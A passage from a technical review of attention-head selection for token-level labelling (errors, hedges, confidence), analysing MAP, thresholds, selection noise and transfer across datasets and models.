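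| Method | FCE MAP | FCE F1 | BEA MAP | BEA F1 | CoNLL MAP | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 33.95 | 23.19 | 27.01 | 16.73 | 14.15 | 1.63 |
| LIME | 37.90 | 24.60 | 31.41 | 2.09 | 78.44 | 57.14 |
| Chosen head | 48.04 | 24.34 | 40.55 | 19.69 | 79.82 | 25.64 |
| Soft attention | 48.90 | 32.16 | 35.79 | 22.92 | 20.04 | 8.45 |
| Weighted soft attention | 53.91 | 33.31 | 41.07 | 24.35 | 91.18 | 67.28 |
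| Original network | 48.56 | 28.73 | 31.69 | 18.53 | 87.82 | 72.42 |

The chosen head did surprisingly well on MAP, given that nobody designed it to score tokens. It beat LIME on all three datasets, though only narrowly on CoNLL 2010. On BEA 2019 it came within about half a point of weighted soft attention and was almost nine points ahead of the original network. It did much worse on F1, barely beating random scores on FCE and reaching less than half of LIME's F1 on CoNLL 2010.

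On CoNLL 2010, a much simpler method slightly outperformed the chosen head on both MAP and F1. Rei and Søgaard had also tried counting words. For each sequence of one to three words, they computed the share of its occurrences that fall in positive sentences, then scored each word by the geometric mean over the sequences that contain it. This method uses only sentence labels and needs no neural network. It reached a MAP of 81.78 and an F1 of 26.59 on CoNLL 2010, where writers hedge with a small set of words such as "may" and "suggest" that counting can pick out. On FCE, it reached a MAP of only 37.75, ten points below the head. Whether a word such as "in" is an error depends on the words around it, which gives the transformer an advantage.

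Rei and Søgaard also trained a network directly on token-level labels, as a rough upper limit. It reached a MAP of 59.13 and an F1 of 34.76 on FCE, compared with 96.54 and 79.08 on CoNLL 2010. Finding learners' errors was therefore hard even with full supervision, so the single-head method only partly explains the low scores on FCE.

Bujel and colleagues do not say which heads were chosen or how widely the 144 heads differed. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the method, because the published figures fit both a case where the choice of head hardly matters and one where it matters a great deal. If the median head had a MAP of 75 on CoNLL 2010, the choice would make little difference and a few labelled sentences would be enough to make it. If the median were 20 and a single head stood out, performance would depend heavily on finding that head.

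It is also doubtful that the chosen head's figures are averages over the five seeds. When runs differ, the average of their F1 scores is a little lower than the F1 computed from average precision and average recall. For example, the classifier's sentence-level results on FCE have an average precision of 84.25 and an average recall of 84.93, which would give an F1 of 84.59, but the reported F1 is 84.51. For the word labels from the chosen head and from LIME, the reported F1 matches the one computed from precision and recall to the second decimal on all three datasets. The simplest explanation is that the chosen head's figures come from one trained model, in which case they don't show how much the result varies between training runs. Alternatively, the five runs may have been almost identical, or Bujel and colleagues may have computed these F1 scores from averages.

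### How MAP treats sentences with nothing to find

Most sentences in CoNLL 2010 have no positive word, and software does not always skip such sentences when it computes MAP. TorchMetrics' *Retrieval Mean Average Precision (MAP)*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, describes settings that count a case with no positive item as 0 (the default), count it as 1, or skip it.

The published results rule out the first two possibilities. Rei and Søgaard cite a count in which 19.44% of the sentences in a collection of biomedical papers contained a hedge. If the proportion in CoNLL 2010 is similar, counting sentences without a hedge as 0 would limit even a perfect ranking to a MAP of about 19, but the chosen head's MAP was 79.82. Counting them as 1 would give random scores a MAP above 80, but the reported MAP for random scores was 14.15. The evaluation must therefore skip sentences without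 a hedge.

Skipping them affects the choice of head as well as the final figures. If the development data resemble the test data, about four in five CoNLL 2010 sentences don't affect which head is chosen.

The chance level of MAP also needs care. People often assume that random scores have an average precision equal to the share of positive items. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that the true value is higher, and much higher for short lists. With two relevant items among five, it is 0.593 instead of 0.40. Bestgen computes the value by summing over all positions at which each relevant item could stand. For R positive words in a sentence of N words, the sum simplifies to

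E[AP] = (1/N) · [H + (R − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The word at rank n is positive with probability R/N. If it is, each of the n − 1 words above it is positive with probability (R − 1)/(N − 1), so the expected precision at that rank is (1 + (n − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1))/n. Summing this expected precision over all ranks and dividing by N gives the formula.

For a sentence of 16 words with three errors, H is 3.38 and random scores have an expected average precision of 0.32, although only 19% of the words are errors. This is how random scores could have a MAP of 33.95 on FCE, where 15% of all words are errors. Leaving out the error-free sentences raises the share of errors in the rest, and short sentences account for the remaining difference.

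On FCE, the chosen head covers 21% of the distance from random to perfect ranking, calculated as (48.04 − 33.95)/(100 − 33.95). It covers 19% on BEA 2019 and 76% on CoNLL 2010. Weighted soft attention covers 30%, 19% and 90% on the same datasets. The chosen head therefore ranked uncertainty words well but ranked errors only modestly better than chance.

### Why a good ranking gave poor labels

LIME and the chosen head ranked words about equally well on CoNLL 2010, with MAPs of 78.44 and 79.82, but LIME's F1 was 57.14 and the head's was 25.64. So the head's ranking can't be the main problem. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, 2022), a thesis on the same task for longer texts, notes that a high MAP with a low F1 may point to a problem with the threshold. Bujel and colleagues print two sentences that illustrate how this happens.

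The threshold tuned on the CoNLL 2010 development data was 0.32. In the sentence about Th17 cells, the method therefore labelled "seems" (0.37) as a hedge but missed "may" (0.17). The other sentence contains no hedge, but the method wrongly labelled "shown" as one because it scored 0.67. Much of the remaining weight went to the full stop. Bujel and colleagues suspect that the error arose because the attention weights must add up to a fixed total. The other methods mostly gave every word in that sentence a score close to zero.

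No single threshold labels both sentences correctly, because it would have to be below 0.17 to include "may" and at least 0.67 to exclude "shown". Yet the first sentence has perfect average precision, judging by the printed scores, because "seems" and "may" rank above the other words. The second sentence doesn't count toward MAP.

For these two sentences alone, a threshold just below 0.17 would be better than 0.32, since it would catch "may" with few or no added false alarms. Over the whole dataset it would be worse. Sentences without a hedge are about four times as common as sentences with one, and the token weights in each still sum to 1. Lowering the threshold therefore finds a few more hedges but adds false alarms in many more sentences.

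The reported precision and recall make it possible to work out roughly what each method did with 10,000 words of CoNLL 2010, of which about 83 express uncertainty:

| Method | Words labelled positive | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 68 | 43 | 25 | 40 |
| Chosen head | 112 | 25 | 87 | 58 |
| Soft attention | 1,596 | 71 | 1,525 | 12 |
| Weighted soft attention | 111 | 65 | 46 | 18 |

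The chosen head and weighted soft attention labelled almost the same number of words, but the head got 25 right and weighted soft attention got 65. Plain soft attention failed differently, by giving high scores to far too many words.

Choosing the head by MAP may have made the problem worse. Suppose two development sentences contain one hedge each and eight contain none. Head A gives the hedge the top score, 0.50, in both sentences that have one, but it also gives some word 0.50 in each of the other eight. Head B gives the hedge 0.50 in one of the two sentences, but in the other it gives the hedge 0.30 and a different word 0.35. In the eight sentences without hedges, head B puts nearly all its attention weight on the special tokens, so no word scores above 0.05.

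| | MAP | Words labelled at the best threshold | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Head B | 75 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |

Step 4 would keep head A, and no amount of tuning in step 5 could then bring F1 above 0.33. If the aim is to label words rather than to rank them, it seems better to choose the head and the threshold together, by F1. (This works only if one doesn't rescale the scores after dropping the special tokens.)

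Another remedy is to label words only in sentences that the classifier has marked as positive. On CoNLL 2010, the classifier found 88.63% of the uncertain sentences, and 84.90% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain, so this filter would remove most false alarms like "shown". The threshold would also have to be lower, because at 0.32 the head finds only 30% of the hedges. Even with no false alarms, F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.30/(1 + 0.30), or about 0.46. With plain sentences excluded, the threshold could drop below 0.17, and the method would catch both "seems" and "may".

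Adapting the threshold to each sentence does not solve the problem by itself. Rei and Søgaard tried this on gradient-based scores, which also lack a natural threshold. They labelled a word positive if its score was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the sentence's average. On CoNLL 2010 this gave a MAP of 80.38 but an F1 of only 16.18, with a precision of 9.13. Even a sentence with no positive words can have words that score well above its average, so a relative threshold produces false alarms there too.

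The tuned threshold was 0.08 on the two datasets of learners' errors. A threshold this low allows for several errors in one sentence, since up to 12 words can score above it, compared with three above 0.32. But 0.08 is also the average score in a sentence of 12 or 13 tokens, so ordinary words in short sentences will exceed it. In the FCE sentence that Bujel and colleagues print, neither the head nor LIME gave the words useful scores.

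The chosen head's F1 of 24.34 on FCE is even worse than the comparison with the random baseline suggests. Labelling every word in the test data as an error would give a precision of 15.11 and a recall of 100, and therefore an F1 of 26.3, which is higher than the head achieved with its tuned threshold. On BEA 2019, labelling every word as an error gives an F1 of 18.3, a little below the head's 19.69.

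This is odd, because a threshold of zero labels every word positive, and a full search on the development data should have included it. Perhaps the search covered only part of the range, or errors were rarer in the development data than in the test data. Either way, F1 is a poor guide when positive words are this common, since a method can raise its score by labelling almost everything. Soft attention got its F1 of 32.16 on FCE by labelling about 65% of all words as errors, which would be useless to a student. The chosen head labelled about 13% of the words, and roughly a quarter of those were errors.

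On BEA 2019, LIME's ranking was better than chance, but its threshold of 0.01 failed badly. LIME found only 1.13% of the errors with it, and its F1 was 2.09, far below that of random scores.

### Is the method zero-shot?

Rei and Søgaard call their task zero-shot because they train the network without labelled words. Their method needs no labelled words after training either, because its scores have a natural threshold of 0.5. Two extra terms in the training objective help keep that threshold meaningful. One pushes the lowest score in each sentence towards 0, and the other pushes the highest towards the sentence's label, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

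The single-head method uses labelled words both to choose the head and to set the threshold. Bujel and colleagues note that tuning the threshold rules out truly zero-shot use, but the method depends more fundamentally on the labels used to choose the head. Without them, there are 144 rankings and no way to tell which to trust. Once a head is chosen, one can show a student its top two or three words even without a threshold. The MAP figures for the chosen head, like the F1 figures, are therefore not zero-shot results.

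The name can be defended on the grounds that the token-level labels don't affect the model's weights, and choosing one of 144 heads takes at most log₂ 144, or about seven, bits of information from them. Methods without a head to choose also tend to use token-level labels somewhere. Bujel and colleagues tuned LIME's threshold, and in the thesis Bujel set the training options for soft attention partly by token-level F1 on development data. But in those cases the labels adjust a method that already gives each word a definite score. It is fairer to say that the single-head method is trained on sentence labels and tuned on word labels.

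Anyone who can run steps 3 to 5 has a set of sentences with every relevant word marked, and could train a small word classifier on them instead. The method should therefore be compared with such a classifier. Bujel and colleagues report no such comparison, so it remains unclear whether choosing a head is the best use of the labels. Rei and Søgaard's supervised network doesn't settle this, because it learned from the full training set.

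Even the sentence labels in these experiments come from marked words. The code for Rei and Søgaard's network, marekrei's *Multi-Level Tagger*, reads a file with one label per word and builds the sentence labels from those. In its example, "I saws the show", the label on "saws" makes the whole sentence positive. Sentence labels made this way always agree with the word labels. In a real application, people would judge whole sentences without marking words, and would sometimes overlook an error or disagree about what counts as one. The classifier would then learn from noisier labels, and its attention might match the marked words less well.

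The source of the scores can be fixed in advance, so that no labelled words are needed to choose it. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, which shares its title with the thesis. They used the attention from [CLS] in the last layer of Longformer, a transformer for long documents. They labelled the top-scoring words positive and set the number of words by the share of marked words in each dataset, which required a little information from the labels. On film reviews in which people had marked the evidence for the reviewer's opinion, the ranking was slightly worse than chance. MAP was 7.85 for positive reviews and 9.03 for negative ones, compared with 8.46 and 9.90 for random scores.

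The comparison with the chosen head is loose because the model, the task and the length of the texts differ (most of the reviews are longer than 512 words). Still, it gives reason to doubt that the last layer is a safe default when there are no labels for choosing a head.

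## Testing the chosen head on new examples and new datasets

A head's MAP depends on which sentences happen to be in the development data, and another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different figure. The head with the highest MAP of the 144 is usually good, but its MAP on this sample is probably also higher than its average across such samples. Selection noise is the part of its lead that is due to chance.

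### The size of selection noise

Suppose all 144 heads of RoBERTa-base are equally good, and each measured MAP has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 144 errors averages about 2.6 standard errors, so the head with the highest measured MAP will look about 5 points better than it is. With the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, the largest error averages 3.25 standard errors, or 6.5 points.

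Seven times as many heads therefore raise selection noise by only about a quarter. The amount of data matters more. MAP is a mean over sentences, so its standard error is σ/√n, where n is the number of sentences with a positive word and σ is the standard deviation of average precision between sentences. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse K models scored on the same validation data. For independent errors without heavy tails, their result limits the winner's expected excess to σ√(2 ln K / n). The table gives the expected excess itself for equally good heads, assuming that σ is 30 points:

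| Sentences with a positive word | Standard error | Excess with 144 heads | Excess with 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 225 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 900 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

In a dataset like CoNLL 2010, where about four in five sentences contain no hedge, it takes roughly 1,150 labelled sentences to get 225 that contain one.

In practice the errors are not independent, because every head is scored on the same sentences. Some sentences are easy for any head, such as short ones in which half the words are marked. If the sample contains many of these, all 144 MAPs rise together and no head gains an advantage. De la Pena and colleagues prove that a shift shared by all candidates does not affect selection noise. If the errors of any two heads have correlation ρ, the noise shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve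 it, from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Real differences between heads also reduce it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for systems that try out several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. On fresh selection data, the winner's score overstates its true value by an average of

(1 − h²) · σ_w · κ_K

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ_K is the expected maximum from above (2.6 for 144 candidates), and h² is the share of a candidate's measured lead over the average that is real. For 144 heads with a standard error of 2 points and normally distributed true MAPs, this gives:

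| Standard deviation of true MAP | Winner's measured lead over the average head | Real lead | Overstatement | Shortfall from the truly best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If all the heads are equally good, the winner's lead on the development data is due to chance, and choosing another head would make no difference. Choosing the wrong head hurts performance most when the true differences between heads are about as large as the noise. Bujel and colleagues scored the chosen head on separate test data, which avoids overstating its performance, but a better head may already have been rejected on the development data. They don't publish the spread of scores across the 144 heads, so we can't tell which row of the table fits their results.

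### Checks within one dataset

The simplest check is to choose the head on one part of the data and measure it on another. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence over a conversation, does this for heads that attend to certain letters in the prompt. It chooses the heads on separate blocks of conversation, so no trial is used both to select a head and to evaluate it. However, it keeps the same heads in every resample when estimating its margins of error, so those margins leave out the uncertainty about which heads to use. Anyone who reports a margin of error for a chosen head has the same problem.

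Labelled sentences are scarce here, and nested cross-validation wastes fewer of them than a single split does. Researchers can divide the data into five parts, for example, choose a head on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. Because each head is tested on sentences that were not used to choose it, the selection does not inflate the average of the five scores. Researchers can also see whether the same head was chosen each time.

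Another option is to estimate the overstatement and subtract it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares such corrections for randomized experiments, where the overstatement is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. In those cases, some corrections based on resampling subtract too much and make the winner look worse than it is. When one candidate is clearly ahead, the uncorrected figure is often the most accurate, because correcting it and splitting the data both add noise.

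Resampling better shows how easily a different head could have been chosen. One draws n sentences at random with replacement from the n development sentences, recomputes every head's MAP, and records which head scores highest. Repeating this a thousand times gives the share of samples in which each head comes first. This takes very little computing, because each head's average precision on each sentence stays the same and only the averages change. For learners' essays, it is better to draw whole essays than single sentences, because sentences by one writer tend to contain similar mistakes.

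If 144 heads were equally good and had independent errors, the original winner would still win roughly a fifth of the draws, about thirty times an equal share, because every draw reuses the data on which it first won. Winning 20% of the draws is therefore no evidence that a head is special, but a share of 95% strongly suggests that it is the best head for this kind of sentence.

One can also test the gap between the first head and the second. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) shows that, under mild conditions, an ordinary two-tailed test of the winner against the runner-up can establish that the winner is truly the best, with no correction for the number of candidates. If the heads' scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the difference between two heads has a standard error of 2.8, so the winner needs a lead of about 5.5 points to pass at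 the 5% level. If all 144 heads were equal, chance alone would give the winner a lead of about 0.7 points over the runner-up.

Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, show that this test can fail badly when some candidates have larger errors than others. In their example, the best of five candidates has a much noisier score than the rest and lands below third place. The test of first against second gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, wrongly confirming the top scorer as the best. Their own test, which also compares the top scorer with the lower-ranked candidates, gives 0.42. Heads may well differ in this way. One head might rank the marked word first in half the sentences and last in the others, while another ranks it second or third in all of them.

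The test by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that the heads' scores are independent, but scores measured on the same sentences are not. To compare two heads, one can instead compute the difference in their average precision on each sentence. If the two heads' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.4 points and a lead of 2.8 points is enough, although the guarantee about the other 142 heads no longer strictly holds. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a test for whether the top K candidates are the right set, in any order, which suits someone who wants to keep ten heads.

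### Choosing heads on 1,000 questions

Lin and colleagues carried out several of these checks in their work on confidence. A language model gives each token of its answer a probability, and a common measure of confidence is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. The trouble with this average is that unusual wording lowers it even when the answer is right. They replace it with a weighted average,

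C = Σ_i w_i l_i, with w_i = a_i / Σ_k a_k,

where l_i is the log probability of answer token i and a_i is the attention it receives. Suppose a model answers the question "When did Messi win the World Cup?" with "Messi triumphed in 2022", and the four log probabilities are −0.1, −3.0, −0.1 and −0.2. The plain average is −0.85, mostly because of the word "triumphed". If "2022" has a weight of 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each, the score rises to −0.46, which better reflects how sure the model was of the year.

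To get the attention weights, Lin and colleagues show the model the question and its own answer and ask it whether the answer is correct. They ignore the decision and use only the attention from the last token of this prompt to each token of the answer. These weights come from a single row of the attention matrix, whereas the received-attention score averages a column. Their results are therefore evidence about choosing heads in general, and only indirectly about the received-attention score. They also tried a variant without the extra prompt, which uses the attention at the point where the model has just finished its answer.

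They judge a head by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. They tested LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and a 7B version of Google's Gemma on three sets of questions. In CoQA, the model answers questions about a passage it is given, while in TriviaQA and Natural Questions it answers from memory. In each of ten runs, they drew 1,000 questions at random as validation data, ranked the heads on those, and tested the best ones on the remaining questions.

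For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the rankings of the 1,024 heads on the validation and test questions had a Spearman correlation of more than 97%, where 100% means the rankings are identical. So 1,000 questions were plenty to tell good heads from poor ones. They may still be too few to tell the best head from the tenth best. The correlation barely depends on the order at the top, and reversing the top ten heads would lower it by only about two millionths.

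The setup also favours a stable ranking. All 1,024 confidence scores average the same log probabilities with different weights, so an answer that gets a misleading score from one head will often get one from the others too. This makes the errors highly correlated and keeps selection noise small. Received-attention scores, which rate words for errors or uncertainty, are not built from the same log probabilities, so a similar experiment with them might well find a lower correlation.

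A single head gave a significantly higher AUROC than equal weights. Despite the stable ranking, averaging the weights of more heads increased the gain, which peaked at around ten heads (sometimes more) and was smaller with all heads. Without the extra prompt, averaging all heads was significantly worse than equal weights.

Lin and colleagues averaged ten heads because they expected the choice of a single best head to depend partly on noise in the validation data. That is plausible, but averaging could help even if the best head were known, because different heads make mistakes on different answers. The curve alone can't distinguish these explanations, but resampling the validation questions would help. If the same head scored best in nearly every resample and the average of ten heads still beat it, noise in the choice could not be the main reason averaging helps.

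### Moving the heads to another dataset

Lin and colleagues then chose heads on CoQA and used them on the other two datasets. The table compares the CoQA heads with heads chosen on each of those datasets. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs, and the last column gives the share of the gain over equal weights that the CoQA heads kept.

| Dataset and model | Equal weights | Heads chosen on the same dataset | Heads chosen on CoQA | Gain kept |
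|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 71.06 ± 0.54 | 76.65 ± 0.43 | 72.71 ± 3.32 | 30% |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2 | 69.48 ± 0.50 | 73.73 ± 0.49 | 70.94 ± 1.66 | 34% |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 75.81 ± 0.65 | 77.95 ± 0.58 | 77.21 ± 1.06 | 65% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 88.64 ± 0.14 | 90.76 ± 0.18 | 89.70 ± 1.43 | 50% |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2 | 87.86 ± 0.12 | 89.70 ± 0.19 | 88.59 ± 0.85 | 40% |
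| TriviaQA, Gemma | 88.11 ± 0.08 | 89.71 ± 0.14 | 89.03 ± 0.61 | 58% |

On average, the CoQA heads still beat equal weights in all six cases, as Lin and colleagues stress, but they lost between 35% and 70% of their gain, and their results varied far more between runs. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the standard deviation rose from 0.43 to 3.32. If those runs were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten would have done worse than equal weights. The variant without the extra prompt did worse, averaging below equal weights in three of the six cases.

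The larger spread must come mostly from the choice of heads, because the test questions varied about as much in both experiments. On CoQA, the ten runs gave similar results for Mistral (71.79 ± 0.75). So different samples of CoQA questions led to heads that were about equally good on CoQA but very unequal on Natural Questions.

Some of the loss may still be selection noise, because CoQA is poorly suited to choosing heads. Mistral answered 92% of its questions correctly, so a validation sample of 1,000 contains only about 80 wrong answers, compared with about 470 for Natural Questions. This raises the standard error of a head's AUROC from roughly 1.5 points to 2.5. Good heads also stand out less on CoQA, where attention weighting added only 1.2 points for Mistral, compared with 5.6 on Natural Questions. Choosing the heads on several thousand CoQA questions would show how much of the loss is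 due to noise and how much to the difference between the datasets.

A ranking of heads can therefore be very stable within a dataset but much less reliable across datasets, and resampling the first dataset cannot detect this. Researchers can resample FCE to check whether more essays from the same source would lead to the same head. They need some labelled sentences from BEA 2019 to check whether that head also works there, and should compare it with both the best and the median head on that dataset. MAP is the better measure here, because F1 would also depend on whether the threshold from FCE works on BEA 2019.

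### Similar tests on newer models

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They ranked its heads by how much attention they send to the part of an image that a question is about, then counted how many of the top 100 stayed the same when they changed one part of the setup:

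| What changed | Heads shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96 to 99 |
| The images (comic panels or photographs) | 84 (range 78 to 91) |
| The type of question | 55 (range 35 to 79) |
| The tokens whose attention they measured | 49 (range 36 to 79) |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine. New images alone changed the set only modestly. The effect in the last row is large, so a head chosen by the last token's attention may be a poor choice for a score that averages over many tokens.

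A high overlap among 100 heads also says little about the first few. In one setup, the single best head was the same for comics and photographs, but only about a third of the heads were the same when Kadir and Sonntag compared the top three to eight. The overlap settled at 80% to 85% only from about 40 heads on. That is encouraging for anyone using one head, though it is a single case. (The overlap also doesn't measure performance, since a head that drops out may be nearly as good as its replacement.)

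Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, looked for heads in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a document-search model, that attend to the clue in one document that leads to the next. They selected eight of the 32 heads in one layer using questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, then used the same eight on MuSiQue and HotpotQA. On all three datasets, the heads that attended most to such clues were mainly in the middle and late layers. That agreement concerns layers, so it doesn't show that the same eight heads would rank first on each dataset. All three datasets also consist of questions that require combining several documents, so switching between them is a much smaller change than moving from CoQA to Natural Questions.

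In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) presented a method that looks for signs that an answer is false. Without using labels, it picks the head in each layer that attends most to the immediately preceding token. They counted how often each head was picked, as in the resampling check, but over individual answers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same head was picked most often on both translation and CoQA in 11 of the 13 layers they used.

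The other two layers show how a head chosen on one dataset can be a poor choice for another. In layer 10, head 10 won 88% of the time on translation but only 4% on CoQA, while head 0 went from 12% to 95%. In layer 14, one head won 84% of the time on translation, but no head won more than 27% on CoQA.

These differences may matter little for this method. Fixing one head per layer for each dataset, using 100 validation examples, gave an average score of 0.394, compared with 0.395 when the method picked heads afresh for every answer (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The final score uses 13 layers as well as the token probabilities, so one badly chosen head affects it less than it would affect a method that relies on a single head.

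How well a head transfers may depend on what it does. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines models that classify a text after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt, and compares the top 3% of heads across seven datasets. Heads that mainly attend to the labels in the examples overlapped more between datasets than heads that attend to the text being classified and help match it to a label. Finding errors or words of uncertainty seems closer to what the second group does, since it depends on the content of the text, so a head chosen for it would probably transfer less well.

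## How the best head changes with the task, the layer and the input

Even within one dataset, the head that does best on average may be a poor choice for many of the texts. Mylonas and colleagues tested this by choosing a head separately for each text. They used BERT and DistilBERT on seven datasets: two of hate speech, two of medical text (brain scan notes and cancer abstracts), film reviews, short texts labelled for emotion and style, and pairs of sentences in which one implies or contradicts the other. Four of these datasets have words marked by people, and the cancer abstracts have whole sentences marked.

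### 784 ways to read BERT's attention

Their method, Optimus, turns a model's attention matrices into word scores in three steps. The first combines the heads within each layer by averaging their matrices, multiplying them, or keeping one of the twelve, which gives 14 options. The second does the same with the layers, which gives 14 more for BERT. The third takes one of the four readings described earlier, such as the column mean or the row of [CLS]. This makes 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 combinations for BERT and 14 × 8 × 4 = 448 for DistilBERT, which has only six layers.

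In BERT, 576 of the 784 combinations use one head of one layer. Of these, 144 take the column mean, which gives the received-attention score for each of BERT's 144 heads. The other 208 combinations average or multiply over heads, layers or both.

To choose among the combinations without human marks, Mylonas and colleagues devised a test called Ranked Faithful Truthfulness (RFT). For a text of S tokens it works like this:

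1. Record the probability p that the classifier gives to its label on the full text.
2. Replace token i with [UNK], which stands for an unknown word, and record the new probability p_i. Do this for each token in turn.
3. If the token's score is positive, set v_i = p − p_i. If it is negative, set v_i = p_i − p, and if it is zero, set v_i = −|p − p_i|.
4. Rank the tokens by the absolute size of their scores, and divide each v_i by the token's rank r_i.
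5. Average over the tokens: RFT = (1/S) Σ_i v_i / r_i.

Ordinary attention weights are never negative, so in practice only the ranking matters. Say a classifier calls "It may rain" uncertain with a probability of 0.90. Replacing "may" lowers this to 0.40, replacing "rain" lowers it to 0.80, and replacing "It" lowers it to 0.88. Three possible rankings then get these values:

| Ranking | Sum over tokens | RFT |
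|---|---|---|
| may, rain, It | 0.50/1 + 0.10/2 + 0.02/3 | 0.186 |
| rain, may, It | 0.10/1 + 0.50/2 + 0.02/3 | 0.119 |
| It, rain, may | 0.02/1 + 0.10/2 + 0.50/3 | 0.079 |

Mylonas and colleagues replace tokens instead of deleting them because deleting a token moves its neighbours closer together. In one of their examples, the attention from "metric" to "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 when they deleted "is", but only to 0.08 when they replaced it with [UNK].

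The altered texts are the same for all 784 combinations, so the classifier has to run only S extra times. That is still slow for long texts. Choosing a combination took about 3 seconds for a hate speech post and 132 seconds for a film review, while using a combination fixed in advance took about 0.01 seconds for the review.

RFT changes one token at a time, so it can underrate tokens that carry the same information. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", either word alone may be enough for the classifier to classify the review as negative. Replacing one of them then barely changes the probability, and a head gets almost no credit for ranking both at the top.

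As a check, Mylonas and colleagues averaged each combination's RFT over a dataset's test texts and compared it with the combination's agreement with human marks, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (which is close to average precision). For BERT, the correlation was 0.96 on one of the hate speech datasets but only 0.51 on film reviews, with an average of 0.73 over the five datasets with marks. For DistilBERT, the average was 0.84. So a combination with a high average RFT usually agrees well with human marks. These averages are much weaker evidence about whether RFT picks the right combination for a single text.

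### Which combinations won

Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each option was part of the best combination for a text, this time judging combinations by their agreement with human marks instead of by RFT.

| Option | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Heads: average of all | 27% |
| Heads: the sixth | 10% |
| Heads: each of the other eleven | 5–7% |
| Layers: average of all | 36% |
| Layers: the first, in BERT | 10% |
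| Layers: the last, in DistilBERT | 13% |

Single heads took about 72% of the wins, so an even split over the twelve head numbers would give each 6%, which is nearly what the table shows. This doesn't establish that no head is special or that the best one changes from text to text, because the counts add up heads with the same number in different layers. The sixth head of layer 2 and the sixth head of layer 9 have separate weights. Even within a layer the numbering is arbitrary, since swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the output matrix W^O, would not change what the model computes.

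The flat counts rule out the possibility that a single head always wins for each pair of dataset and model. Five datasets and two models make ten pairs, so at least two of the twelve head numbers would then have no wins. But the counts don't rule out a small group of winning heads for each pair. If ten heads, scattered over the layers, shared all the wins in each pair, these hundred heads would fall fairly evenly on the twelve numbers. The counts would then look much as they do, even though 134 of BERT's 144 heads never won on any given dataset. Counting the wins of every head in every layer separately, one dataset at a time, would show whether this happens.

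Layer numbers are meaningful because each layer works on the output of the one before. BERT's first layer won twice as often as a typical layer among the other eleven, which won about 5% of the time each. DistilBERT's last layer had a smaller lead over its other five, which won 9% or 10% each. The most successful layers were at opposite ends of the two models, so these results give no rule for which layer to try first.

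Averaging over heads is one of 14 options, so its 27% is almost four times an even share. Ties may explain part of this. When a text has only one marked word, every combination that ranks this word first gets a perfect score. The published search procedure tries the averages first and replaces an earlier option only if a later one scores strictly higher. If the counts follow the same rule, averaging wins every tie it is in.

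Such ties are probably common. In a text of ten words with one marked, a random ranking puts the marked word first one time in ten, so about 78 of 784 random rankings would look perfect. Selection noise is greatest here because each winner is chosen on a single text. A head that wins on this text may do no better than average on the next.

### One choice per text or one per dataset

Mylonas and colleagues compared two ways of using RFT. One picks the combination with the highest RFT for each text separately. The other adds up the RFT of each combination over a set of texts, picks the best, and uses it for all later texts. The table gives the mean rank of each approach among ten methods, where 1 is best:

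| Method | BERT, RFT | BERT, human marks | DistilBERT, RFT | DistilBERT, human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads and layers | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Chosen once per dataset | 5.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Chosen for each text | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| LIME | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Choosing the combination with the highest RFT for each text always gives an RFT at least as high as a fixed choice does, because the fixed combination is one of the options.

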